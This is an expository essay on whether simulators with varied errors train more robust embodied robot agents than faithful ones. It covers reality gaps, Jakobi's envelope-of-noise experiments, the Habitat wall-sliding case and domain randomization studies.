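# Whether a simulator with varied errors can train more robust embodied agents than a faithful one

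## What it means for a simulator to be wrong, and for an agent to exploit the error

An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts through a body, real or simulated. Most are robots, such as warehouse arms, four-legged walking machines and self-navigating vacuum cleaners. *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which covers how embodied agents learn, contrasts them with software that works purely on symbols or digital data. An embodied agent's actions change its surroundings or its place in them, and so change what it senses next.

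The rule that turns what the agent senses into actions is its policy. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but for many tasks they now train one by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the total reward larger. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. In symbols, training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return,

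J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Training of this sort can take hundreds of millions of steps, more than a physical robot could withstand, so engineers run much of it in a simulator. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes a simulator as a program that encodes how a system behaves and computes the states it passes through. Programmers write most simulators from the equations of physics, but some, called world models, are learned from data. No simulator is exact, and Liu and David list friction, air resistance, changes of light, noise and sensor delays among the things that idealised assumptions leave out.

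The reality gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance in the real world, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) instead calls this quantity the performance gap and uses "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments. It argues that a simulator cannot replicate the real world exactly and does not need to, because a policy can tolerate some differences. A small performance gap does not prove that a policy is good, because a robot that never moves fails equally in simulation and in the real world.

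Engineers can narrow the gap by raising the simulator's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the real system. They do this partly through system identification, which means measuring the robot and fitting the simulator to the measurements. Domain randomization instead trains the policy across many simulators with randomly drawn physics or appearance. Most of these simulators are wrong about the real robot, but in different ways, so a behaviour that depends on one error earns little reward in simulators without that error. By this argument, a varied, inaccurate simulator could train a more robust agent than a more accurate one with a fixed flaw.

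### Shared errors, varying errors, noise and missing detail

A simulator can be inaccurate in at least four ways. Suppose an engineer trains a robot vacuum cleaner in a thousand simulated flats. If the carpet in every flat grips the wheels twice as well as real carpet, the simulator has a shared error. If the simulator draws a new grip for each flat, too high in some and too low in others, it has a varying error. Noise within an episode changes from one reading to the next, as when the simulated distance sensor reads 41 centimetres to a table leg, then 39, then 40, while neither the leg nor the vacuum cleaner moves. Missing detail is an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as a battery running down. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model batteries, although a drop in voltage immediately lowers the torque that the motors can deliver.

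A varying error and noise both involve random numbers, but a policy must handle them differently. If the wheels' grip stays constant for a whole episode, a policy with some memory can estimate after a few turns how far each turn carries the robot, and adjust. It can't learn to predict independent sensor jitter this way, so it can only average the jitter out or keep a margin. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, therefore recommends redrawing each simulated quantity on the timescale on which the real one varies: an object's mass stays fixed within an episode, sensor noise changes with every reading, and a motor's response drifts slowly with temperature and wear.

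Random variation can also hide an error that every simulated world shares. Many simulators add Gaussian noise of constant size to their sensor readings, so the readings differ but the noise has the same distribution in every world. Real sensor noise depends on motion, temperature, lighting and surfaces, and the error in one reading often resembles the error in the previous one. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may overfit to the simple noise and fail under real noise.

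The same thing can happen with physical quantities. In one setting of *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026), which compares measuring with randomizing, the simulator drew a mass from between 0.5 and 1.5 when the true value was 2.0. The mass varied from world to world but was always too low, so a policy could have relied on the low mass throughout training without meeting a counterexample. For variation to prevent this, the errors have to fall on both sides of the true value, or at least vary enough that no false assumption the policy could exploit holds in every world.

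Missing detail is usually a shared error too. *Physical AI* distinguishes parameter errors, which calibration can fix, from structural errors, such as leaving out the twisting of a cable or the give of a soft gripper pad, which no choice of parameter values can fix. In its hypothetical example, office robots stall when pulling open a kitchen drawer that opened easily in simulation, because the real drawer has a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated one lacks. Randomizing the friction and weight of a thousand simulated drawers would not add a damper to any of them. Random resistance to the pull might still teach the policy to cope, but that would need to be tested.

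### Agents that slid along walls

A simulator's errors can hurt a policy even when the policy doesn't exploit them. For example, a robot vacuum trained on simulated carpet with too much grip may stop too late on real carpet. A policy exploits an error when it scores well in training by relying on something true only of the simulator. This requires an error that raises the reward and that the agent can reach by its own actions. Reinforcement learning is good at finding such errors because it searches for whatever raises the reward, whether or not it would work outside the simulator. According to *Physical AI*, policies can exploit objects that pass into one another, false impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide.

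*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) documented a case in Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. The agent had to reach a point, given by its distance and direction, in a building it had never seen. It could turn 30 degrees left or right, move forward 25 centimetres, or stop, and an episode counted as a success if the agent stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. A second score, success weighted by path length (SPL), also rewarded short routes.

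When an agent walked into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the wall to a new position, as video games often do to make movement smooth for human players. Habitat then measured the distance travelled as a straight line from the old position to the new one, and at a corner that line could run through the wall. Agents therefore got credit for routes shorter than the shortest route a solid body could take. The real robot, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, had bump sensors that forced it to stop on contact.

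To find out how much this distorted the scores, the researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in a real room in three layouts, scanned each layout in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. They ran nine trained agents through the same routes in the real room and in simulation, 810 runs in all. They then computed the correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores, where 1 means simulation predicts the real differences between agents perfectly and 0 means it doesn't predict them at all.

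With the settings of a public Habitat competition held in 2019, the correlation was 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for SPL. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. The researchers then tried different values for two settings of the test simulator, sliding and the amount of random error in the agent's movements. Prediction was best with sliding off and no random error, which raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. The number of agent pairs that simulation ranked in the wrong order by SPL fell from nine to five out of 36.

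*Out of the Box* (2021), which also ran simulation-trained agents on a LoCoBot, reports the same problem. Its agents often exploited the simulator's physics to slide along walls. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) adopted the corrected settings, with sliding turned off.

However, this change improved the simulator only as a test, because the nine agents it graded stayed the same. The published scores give a mixed answer on whether training with sliding also made agents worse. Three of the nine had trained with sliding on. On episodes in scanned buildings from the Gibson dataset, their average SPL fell from 0.61 to 0.34 when the researchers switched sliding off. The average for the six agents trained without sliding also fell, from 0.63 to 0.46, so sliding had helped them too, though less. On the real robot, the agents trained with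 sliding scored 0.58 to 0.64, while the others ranged from 0.33 to 0.74, with a lower average. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world, but these three did not in the room where they were tested.

Movement noise complicates the comparison. The three agents trained with sliding had no noise in training, while the other six did, so the effects of the two settings cannot be separated. Among those six, the agent trained with more noise did better on the robot for every type of sensor. With a depth camera, for instance, it scored 0.74 against 0.59. Chance could account for some of this, since there was only one agent for each combination. The same noise made the simulator a worse predictor when the researchers added it to the tests, so a setting that makes a simulator predict less well does not necessarily make it worse for training.

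The case also shows that variety in the training worlds works against exploitation only if it changes the part of the simulator that is wrong. The agents had trained in 72 scanned buildings with different rooms, furniture and floor plans, but for those trained with sliding, the same false collision rule applied to every wall in every building. Mixing in other simulators might not have helped either, because Kadian and colleagues found sliding switched on by default in MINOS and DeepMind Lab, and common in Gibson and AI2-THOR.

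### What "more robust" can mean

For an agent trained in simulation, robustness most directly means still working in reality. The usual test is zero-shot transfer, in which engineers run the policy on the robot without further training. The nine navigation agents faced this test in one room with boxy cardboard obstacles.

Robustness can also mean coping with changes in the real world after deployment, such as a wet carpet, a worn wheel or rearranged furniture. A policy might transfer perfectly to a robot just after an engineer has measured everything, then fail a month later when the measurements are out of date. The case for variety looks stronger here than in a single test on a freshly calibrated robot, because no single simulator setting stays correct as the world changes.

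Resistance to deliberate disturbance is a separate property, because an attacker who tampers with a camera image or shoves a robot can choose the moment and direction that do the most damage. Training on randomly drawn errors usually aims at good average performance, but an agent that performs well on average can still fail badly in rare cases, which an attacker will look for. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) accordingly defines robust reinforcement learning by its aim of improving worst-case performance.

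These meanings get mixed up partly because the same mathematics applies to all of them. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) uses one term for an altered observation, whether the cause is an attacker, a mismatch between simulator and reality, or a broken sensor. A method designed for one kind of problem can also help with another. Liu and David describe a technique in which a second agent learns to push the first off course during training, which helps the first cope better with unfamiliar masses and friction. An opponent is therefore useful in training, but success on a new floor is not evidence that the agent is safe against a real opponent.

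### Separating accuracy from breadth

As the carpet example shows, an engineer can choose a simulator's accuracy independently of its coverage, the range of conditions that the training worlds span.

| | Narrow coverage | Broad coverage |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | One simulated flat, with the grip measured on the real carpet | Many simulated flats, each with the grip measured on a different real carpet |
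| **Inaccurate** | One simulated flat, with a guessed grip | Many simulated flats, each with a randomly drawn grip |

Claims for variety often rest on comparing an inaccurate broad simulator with an accurate narrow one, which differ in both accuracy and breadth. If the broad simulator trains the better agent, its breadth may have helped in spite of its errors. The errors themselves may also have helped, for example if a crude simulator runs faster and gives the agent more practice. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to compare narrow with broad at equal accuracy, and accurate with inaccurate at equal breadth. An accurate broad simulator is often the hardest of the four combinations to build, because someone has to measure many real objects, such as carpets, but without one nobody can know whether the broad simulator's inaccuracy made the agent worse.

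Calling a simulator "broad" is also unclear without saying what varies in it. The 72 scanned buildings varied in layout but shared a single rule for collisions. A simulator could instead have one room and a thousand collision rules, so you can't tell which kind of variation a simulator has by counting its worlds.

Some recent work varies fidelity and breadth separately. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tests individual kinds of randomization and the realism of images and physics on real robot arms. *Rethinking Sim2Real* examines whether lower fidelity alone can improve transfer in navigation. But in practice it is hard to change one without changing the other. In *Sim2Dust* (2025), a study of wheeled robots on loose ground, the researchers took a policy trained on varied terrain and trained it further with detailed particle physics. Its performance deteriorated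 at higher speeds, and they suspect this was because the extra training was less varied.

The type of error in the experiment matters as much as the design. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* compares measuring with randomizing and favours measuring first, but its "reality" was a second simulator that obeyed the same equations as the first. Measurement could in principle remove every difference except sensor noise, and there was no missing detail for randomizing to guard against. The paper states that its result is not evidence for fidelity over breadth when the model itself is wrong.

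## Evolved robots and the first case for inaccurate simulators, 1992 to 1998

In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in *Artificial Life and Real Robots* of "a near certainty" that programs which work well on simulated robots will fail completely on real ones. He wrote that real movement is very hard to simulate, and that a real sensor's reading at best roughly matches what the sensor is meant to measure and is often something else entirely.

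The warning applied directly to evolutionary robotics, where researchers evolve policies instead of writing them by hand. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random policies, usually small neural networks. It runs each one on the task and gives it a score, called its fitness. It then creates offspring by copying one of the fitter policies or combining two, with a few random changes, and replaces weaker policies with them. After hundreds or thousands of generations, the population may contain a policy that does the task well. (Papers of the time call a policy a controller and an episode a trial.) Like reinforcement learning, evolution keeps whatever raises the score, so it too can produce policies that exploit a simulator's errors.

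Researchers could avoid simulators by scoring every policy on a real robot, but this was slow. In 1994 Floreano and Mondada needed 65 hours to evolve a policy that drove a small robot around without collisions. In longer experiments, batteries run down, machines break, and someone has to keep putting the robot back at the start.

### Too little noise and too much

In 1992, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey at the University of Sussex suggested that a simulator might still be useful if its builders measured the real robot carefully and added noise to match the measurements. The builders might then add more noise than the real robot has, in the hope of masking the simulator's errors. A policy that worked despite this "envelope of noise" might also work on the real robot.

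In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested parts of this advice on the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 centimetres across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They wrote equations for the robot's sensors and wheels and set the constants by measuring a real Khepera. Then they evolved policies for two tasks. In one, the robot had to drive as fast and straight as it could around a 50-centimetre square arena containing four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to reach a desk lamp at the far end of a larger arena.

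For each task they used three levels of simulated noise: none, the level measured on the real robot, and double that level. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, 30 runs in all. Each run began with 64 random networks and continued for 1,000 fitness evaluations, each of which averaged the scores from two 20-second episodes. They then loaded evolved networks onto the real Khepera and gave each network two marks out of ten, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely the real robot matched that behaviour. The averages were as follows.

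| Task | Simulated noise | Quality in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured noise level did best on both marks in both tasks. This favours an accurate simulator, although each average comes from only five subjective marks and neither column directly measures success on the real robot. The other two levels are harder to rank. Double noise gave a better match than no noise in obstacle avoidance and a slightly worse one in light seeking, but the light-seeking match was worse only because one policy got 2 out of 10. Without that policy, double noise would have averaged 6.25, above the 5.6 for no noise.

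That policy, the most informative of the 30, used two light sensors, one on each side of the robot, and each sensor drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot pointed straight at the lamp, both sensors received a little light, but too little for the network to respond to both at once. With little or no noise, the robot would jitter on the spot. In the simulator with double noise, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold together, so the robot drove forward and scored well. The real Khepera jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

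A policy from the noise-free simulator failed for the opposite reason. It turned through exactly 90 degrees each time, which took the simulated robot round the room indefinitely and earned a high score. The real robot never turned by the same angle twice, so it drifted off this circuit. It then hit things because its network ignored the sensors on one side.

Both policies exploited a shared error. The surplus noise varied randomly from one reading to the next, but its size was the same in every episode, so a policy could rely on it as safely as on the absence of noise. Jakobi and colleagues called their evidence for the envelope of noise inconclusive. In its favour, some policies transferred well even though the simulator ignored differences between individual sensors and used only a simple noise distribution. The researchers also doubted that carefully measured simulators would remain practical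 for robots with more complicated sensing, and expected such robots would still have to evolve in the real world.

### The radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis

Mataric and Cliff took this doubt further in 1996. They argued that if policies transfer only from simulators built and checked with great care, then simulators for complex robots will run so slowly, or take so long to design, that they save no time. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, answered that a simulator can be crude and incomplete, as long as it varies in the right way.

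Jakobi first changed the test of success. The 1995 experiment had compared the robot's behaviour in simulation with its behaviour in reality. He now asked only whether the policy reliably did its task on the real robot. A policy could therefore behave quite differently in the two settings and still succeed, so an inaccurate simulator could be good enough.

Jakobi's central observation was that a simulator has to be accurate only about the things a policy uses. The colour of a wall makes no difference to a robot that has only sonar. The designer therefore chooses what Jakobi called the base set, a small set of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that is enough for the task, such as how the wheels respond to the motors and how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall.

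A working simulator always contains more than the base set, because the program has to supply details that the base set leaves out. Jakobi called these additions implementation aspects. They have no counterpart in reality and can be hard to notice, but a policy can come to depend on them. Suppose the designer knows that a sensor pointing in a certain direction returns a value between 0 and 13. The program has to return specific values, so it might return 7 every time or spread the values evenly over the range. The range is true of the real sensor and belongs to the base set. The rule for choosing values within it is an implementation aspect, unless the real sensor happens to follow the same rule.

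The method then has three steps:

1. Choose the base set and build a model of it, which can be rough.
2. Change every implementation aspect at random from one episode to the next, by so much that a policy cannot score well reliably unless it ignores them all. Jakobi called such a policy "base set exclusive".
3. Change the base set at random from one episode to the next too, but by less. The variation should be wide enough to cover the designer's own estimate of how wrong the model is, and narrow enough that a policy can still learn the task. A policy that copes with this range is "base set robust".

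The last two steps use variation for different purposes. For the robot vacuum cleaner in its simulated flats, the wheels' response would belong to the base set, because no policy can steer without it. The designer would vary the carpet's grip around a best estimate, so that the policy still used the wheels but allowed for some error. If the vacuum had a camera, the designer could completely redraw wallpaper that was irrelevant to cleaning for each episode, so that no policy gained by looking at it. Engineers later applied much the same idea to reinforcement learning under the name domain randomization.

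Jakobi became more cautious in what he claimed for the method. In an earlier version of the article, *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (March 1997), he described policies that scored reliably in such a simulator as "guaranteed" to cross the reality gap. In the published article, he presents the hypothesis as a method that should be judged by its results, and warns that it does not guarantee success every time. He keeps the bolder claim that the degree of inaccuracy doesn't matter in a simulator built by these rules.

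### Why the errors must change between episodes

The light-seeker from 1995 shows that noise with the same distribution in every episode is itself an error that all the episodes share. Adding a lot of noise to everything outside the base set is therefore not enough, although Jakobi says designers will be tempted to stop there.

The remedy is to redraw the character of the noise at the start of each episode, so that some episodes are noisy and others quiet. The light-seeker would then have stalled in the quiet episodes, lowering its average score. Jakobi still wanted noise within each episode because real sensors are noisy. He treated it as part of the base set and thought its level should change between episodes, like everything else.

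A small calculation shows when variation removes an exploit. Suppose an honest strategy scores 0.8 in every simulated world. An exploit scores 1.0 in worlds that contain a certain error and 0 in all others. If the error is present in a share p of the worlds, the exploit's average score is

1.0 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

The exploit therefore beats the honest strategy on average only if the error is present in more than 80% of worlds (p > 0.8). An error shared by all worlds has p = 1, so the exploit wins by 1.0 to 0.8 however many worlds the designer adds. If the error appears in only half of the worlds, the exploit averages 0.5 and loses.

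The 80% comes from the scores in the example. In general, if the honest strategy scores h everywhere, and the exploit scores b where the error is present and c where it is absent, with b greater than both h and c, the exploit wins when

p > (h − c) / (b − c).

An exploit that scores 0.5 without the error outperforms a strategy that doesn't use the error once more than 60% of worlds contain it. On a difficult task, where the strategy that doesn't use the error scores only 0.3, an exploit that scores nothing without the error does better once more than 30% of worlds contain it. Variation therefore gives less protection on hard tasks, because strategies that don't exploit the error score lower.

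These are long-run averages, and an evolutionary algorithm estimates them from only a few episodes at a time. If the error is present in half the worlds, the exploit would outscore the honest strategy in half of single-episode comparisons. Over ten independently drawn episodes, the exploit outscores it only if the error is present in at least nine, which happens about 1% of the time. Jakobi's first test of the method averaged each fitness score over ten episodes. It also rescored both parents whenever they produced an offspring, which made it harder for a policy to survive on one lucky score.

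A third kind of policy could avoid this trade-off by detecting the error. It would exploit the error where it was present and use the honest strategy elsewhere, averaging 0.8 + 0.2p, which beats the honest strategy alone at any p above zero. Such a policy might still work on a real robot, provided it didn't wrongly detect the error there.

In response to such worries, Jakobi conceded that it might be very hard to ensure that the different versions of an implementation aspect have nothing in common. But he argued that if they are unreliable enough, evolution will find a policy that ignores them far more easily than one that uses them reliably. This is a claim about what evolution is likely to find, so the support for it has to come from experiments.

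### A maze with no junction and a camera under flashing lights

Jakobi tried the method on the Khepera with a task that required memory. The robot drove down the stem of a T-shaped maze and passed through a beam of light shining from the left or the right. At the junction it had to turn towards the side the light had come from.

The simulator consisted of two look-up tables, with 72 and 80 values, and about 300 lines of code. It modelled two separate straight corridors rather than a T-maze. The simulated robot drove down the first corridor and received the light signal, and after a set distance the program turned it by 90 degrees and dropped it into the middle of the second. The Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so a wall ahead with open space to the left and right produces much the same readings there as at a real T-junction.

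The simulator differed from a real maze mainly behind the robot, where it had an unbroken wall instead of the opening to the stem. Jakobi treated the sensor readings from that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect, setting them to the maximum in some episodes, to a low value in others, and at random in the rest. He also varied the starting angle, the lengths of the first corridor and its lit section, and the width of both corridors, which ranged from 13 to 23 centimetres.

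Jakobi varied the base set by smaller amounts. In each episode, a different random offset to the wheel speeds made the robot curve when it should have gone straight, and the distances at which the infrared sensors began to respond and reached their maximum also changed. The underlying model was rough and left out momentum, and Jakobi had picked one constant in the sensor formula fairly arbitrarily, without accurate measurement.

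Networks that scored reliably appeared after about 1,000 generations. This took four hours of computing, whereas the same number of episodes on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi loaded one typical network onto the Khepera and ran it 60 times in a row, 20 times in each of three real mazes. It did the task satisfactorily every time. The corridors were 11, 18 and 23 centimetres wide, and the narrowest was outside the range used in training.

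The other test used Sussex's gantry robot, a camera on a motorised frame that moves around an arena as a small wheeled robot would. It had to approach a white triangle on a black wall rather than the white square beside it. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had evolved policies for this task on the gantry itself in 1994, which took about 36 hours. Those policies succeeded about 80% of the time under restricted lighting and failed if someone opened the blinds. When the researchers hung up "disco lights", lamps that flashed at different frequencies, the policies failed completely.

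Jakobi evolved new policies for the disco lights without simulating any lamps. He recorded only that, under the lights, a pixel showing black wall nearly always had a brightness from 0 to 13 and a pixel showing a white shape had 14 or 15. How the brightness varied within those ranges was an implementation aspect. At the start of each episode, the program chose one of three rules: the values changed over time, they changed only when the robot turned, or every pixel in a range had the same value for the whole episode. A policy that relied on either flicker or steady light would therefore fail in some episodes. Pixels showing the floor or ceiling could take any value, so they carried no usable information.

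The gantry had a warped, slightly misaligned mirror, rollers that slid along the rails, and loose drive belts. Jakobi allowed for this by varying the camera's angle, the apparent positions of the shapes, the momentum and the wheel speeds between episodes. One of the evolved networks then made 200 attempts on the real gantry under the disco lights. It succeeded in 98 of 100 with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with the triangle on the left. One of the five failures happened when Jakobi blocked the lights while polishing the rails. In three others, the robot missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time.

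This comes close to comparing a faithful simulator with one that has varied errors. Training on the real gantry is like training in a perfectly faithful simulator that includes only the lighting present at the time. The policy trained in the crude simulator handled far worse lighting. However, Jakobi also used a different kind of network, and his policies had the equivalent of three years of practice. He didn't report a control for either robot in which the same networks evolved in the same simulator without the variation. The tests show that a very inaccurate simulator can produce a robust policy, but not how much of the robustness came from varying the errors.

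A later experiment by Stanton, in *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, included such a control, though only in simulation and with the noise in a different place. Stanton evolved four-legged robots to climb over a wall, with 20 evolutionary runs per condition. Some conditions added random noise to the network's connections each time a robot was built. Stanton then tested the evolved policies with the floor's friction changing from episode to episode, as a stand-in for the reality gap. Policies evolved without noise got significantly worse, while those evolved with it did not.

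Most of the noisy group's advantage was also present when friction stayed constant, though. A result from that group beat one from the other group about 75% of the time under constant friction and about 76% of the time under changing friction. The noise seems mainly to have helped evolution find better policies, with a smaller benefit for coping with an unfamiliar floor.

### Eight legs and no random variation

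The robots in the T-maze and triangle tasks moved in simple ways. Jakobi argued that the method could still be used more widely, because the effort required for a minimal simulation, his term for these stripped-down programs, depends only on the complexity of the base set. A complicated robot may still need only simple facts about the world.

Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998) applied this to a robot about 30 centimetres long with eight legs and sixteen motors. The robot had to walk forwards, turn away from objects that its infrared sensors detected, and back away from anything it bumped into. An accurate simulator would have had to model what happens when legs collide, pull against each other or push while the robot's belly is on the ground. Jakobi left these situations out because a robot that walks properly never gets into them.

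The remaining parts of the simulator were wrong in obvious ways. A leg pushed the robot along even when it was in the air, though less strongly the higher it was. The robot therefore moved fastest by lifting the legs that were swinging back to their starting position as high as possible and pressing the others to the ground, which is also how a real robot should walk. The scoring subtracted points for instability and for dragging the belly. Policies that scored well used only movements that the simulator got roughly right.

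Jakobi reports that the evolved policies made the real robot walk, turn and back away satisfactorily. He gives no measurements, because the robot had no position sensors on its legs. The policies worked despite a programming error that applied the instability penalty more or less at random.

This experiment is evidence for leaving detail out, but not for varying the errors. Jakobi found that he didn't need to vary the simulator at all, because walking tolerated the remaining differences and the sensor model was so simple that it contained nothing misleading for a policy to rely on. The simulator's errors were the same in every episode, and they did no harm because they didn't reward behaviour that would fail on the real robot. Jakobi noted that the approach may be useless for many other robots and tasks, where the designer can't tell in advance which movements a successful policy will need.

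### What variation cannot do

Jakobi stated several limits, including that the base set has to be sufficient for the task. If a designer leaves out too much to save computing time, the policy may have nothing it can use to succeed, and variation cannot restore what is missing. In the T-maze, for example, the policy could succeed only because the simulator included the light signal and the walls.

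Too much variation also prevents anything useful from evolving, as happened on the gantry. Jakobi first tried the type of network that had worked in 1994, but repeated runs produced no policy that scored reliably, so he switched to another type.

Jakobi wrote that a reliable policy from a very inaccurate simulator, with the right variation, is as likely to transfer to the real robot as any other, but that such a policy is much less likely to evolve. A rougher model needs wider variation to cover the real robot, which makes the task harder. Accuracy is therefore still useful in his scheme, because it lets the designer vary the simulator less.

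Another drawback of a minimal simulation is that policies can use only the features the designer put in the base set. A policy that evolves on a real robot can use any feature of its surroundings, including ones no designer would have thought of. Jakobi also saw an advantage in this restriction, since it stops policies from relying on accidental features of the place where they evolved.

Jakobi's condition that the versions of an error have nothing in common is easy to break. For example, simulators of the time usually drew each sensor's noise independently, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, recorded two adjacent light sensors and found that their readings often rose and fell together. The correlation was 85% with a lamp two feet away, but only 5% at one foot. If a designer varied the amount of noise from episode to episode but always drew it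 separately for each sensor, every simulated world would share the assumption of independence.

Meeden tested whether correcting this helped. She evolved policies in simulation to keep a Khepera facing a light. Each sensor's noise was independent in ten runs, while in ten others the same total amount of noise was split between a part shared by all the sensors and a part specific to each. The two groups didn't differ significantly when she moved them to the real robot. After she evolved them further there, the policies that had started with shared noise averaged 0.795 and the others 0.763, a statistically significant difference. When she repeated the experiment with twice as much noise, the two groups performed about the same. The more accurate noise brought only a small gain, but it corrected an error that changing the noise level would not have fixed.

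## Training across randomised simulators, 2016 to 2019

Between 2016 and 2019, several groups trained deep neural networks with domain randomization, much as Jakobi had varied his simulators for small evolved networks. The method is now routine in robot training. Liu and David call it widely adopted, and *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which applies the method to software agents, describes it as a standard response in robotics to the gap between training and deployment.

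### One policy, many simulators

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which parameters of the simulator to vary, such as friction, masses, sensor noise, colours or lighting.
2. Set a range for each parameter and a rule for drawing values from it.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter and run the policy in the resulting simulator.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its average score across all these simulators.

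Earlier methods in control engineering and robot learning drew a fixed set of simulators before training began, as *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) points out. When each episode uses a newly drawn simulator, a policy almost never trains in the same one twice.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, give the objective that training maximises, which in slightly simplified notation is

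J(π) = E_μ[ E_τ[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … ] ].

Here μ is the list of values for one simulator, drawn from a distribution ρ that the engineer chooses. The sequence of states s₀, s₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, … in one episode is τ, which depends on both the policy π and the simulator μ. The reward for taking action a in state s is r(s, a). Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the inner average, E_τ, which is taken over the random variation between episodes in one simulator. The outer average, E_μ, is taken over the different simulators.

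Because training optimises average performance across the simulators, a policy may do a little worse in each one than a policy trained for it alone. *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) therefore describes the method as sacrificing accuracy for robustness.

A network that only recognises something in an image takes no actions and receives no rewards, so training minimises its average error instead. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) divides a simulated scene into relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant properties e, such as its texture. Training minimises the average of l(o(x, e), y) over random x and e, where o(x, e) is the rendered image, y is the right answer and l measures the network's error. If y doesn't depend on e, using e doesn't reduce the error.

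### Corridors and tabletops with random textures

In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone to fly through corridors with one ordinary camera and no real training images. They designed 12 corridor layouts by hand, with junctions, side rooms and doors, and used nine for training. They randomised the wall textures, lighting, furniture and the camera's height and angle. They modelled the geometry more carefully, because training relied on the exact distance to each obstacle. The drone's physics hardly mattered, because the policy only picked a direction within the camera image and the drone flew that way at a set speed.

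The network first learned to predict whether there was an obstacle within a metre in each direction. Reinforcement learning then taught it to predict the longer-term risk of a collision. In a real university building with corridors about 3 metres wide, the finished policy collided 6 times in 164 metres. A policy with only the first stage of training collided 13 times in 162 metres. In a second building with narrower corridors, the counts were 4 and 7 over about 54 metres. Both policies had learned from randomized images, so the comparison shows the benefit of the second training stage but does not test whether randomization helped.

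Sadeghi and Levine tested the randomization on an easier task, in which a network had to mark the parts of an image that showed open space. They checked its answers against depth camera readings for 620 real images from five corridors. They compared networks trained on the same number of images from four sources: the nine randomized corridors, the same nine with fixed textures and lighting, three corridors with fixed textures and lighting, and a realistic 3D scan of a real corridor. The network trained on randomized images did best.

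The scan had an apparent advantage because it came from one of the two test buildings, but training on it worked less well than training on the less accurate, broader simulator. The scan covered only one corridor and the other simulator covered nine, so the extra layouts may have helped as well as the random textures. The comparison with fixed textures in the same nine corridors is cleaner. The varied images worked better there, although neither set was realistic.

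Many of the textures in *CAD2RL* still resembled real materials. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used no realistic textures in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. Their network had to locate a simple solid, such as a cone or a cube, on a table from a single webcam image. Every surface in the simulated room, including the robot and the solid, had a random flat colour, gradient or chequered pattern. The program also varied the lights, the camera, the positions of the objects and the number of irrelevant objects on the table (zero to ten).

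Tobin and colleagues gave the simulator the correct size and shape of each object, fixed the table's height, and placed the simulated camera roughly where the real one stood, then varied its position by a few centimetres. Across 480 real images, the average error was about 1.5 centimetres for most objects. A robot arm using two of the trained networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter.

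The researchers then reduced the variety in the training images. With 10,000 images, accuracy fell significantly when they contained fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. Varied textures did not prepare the network for clutter. Leaving the irrelevant objects out of training raised the error on cluttered tables from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres, but barely changed the error for an object alone on the table, from 1.3 to 1.5. Tobin and colleagues did not compare these images with realistic ones, though they noted that other researchers had had limited success with realistic rendering alone.

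### Pushing a puck with random physics

Peng and colleagues applied the method to the simulator's physics. A robot arm with seven joints had to push a puck to within 7 centimetres of a target on a table. The simulator had 95 random parameters, many of which varied over wide ranges. The mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter to four times its default value, and the damping in each joint from a fifth to twenty times. The puck's mass ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 kilograms, compared with about 0.2 for the real puck. The time between actions also varied, as a simple model of delays in the real arm.

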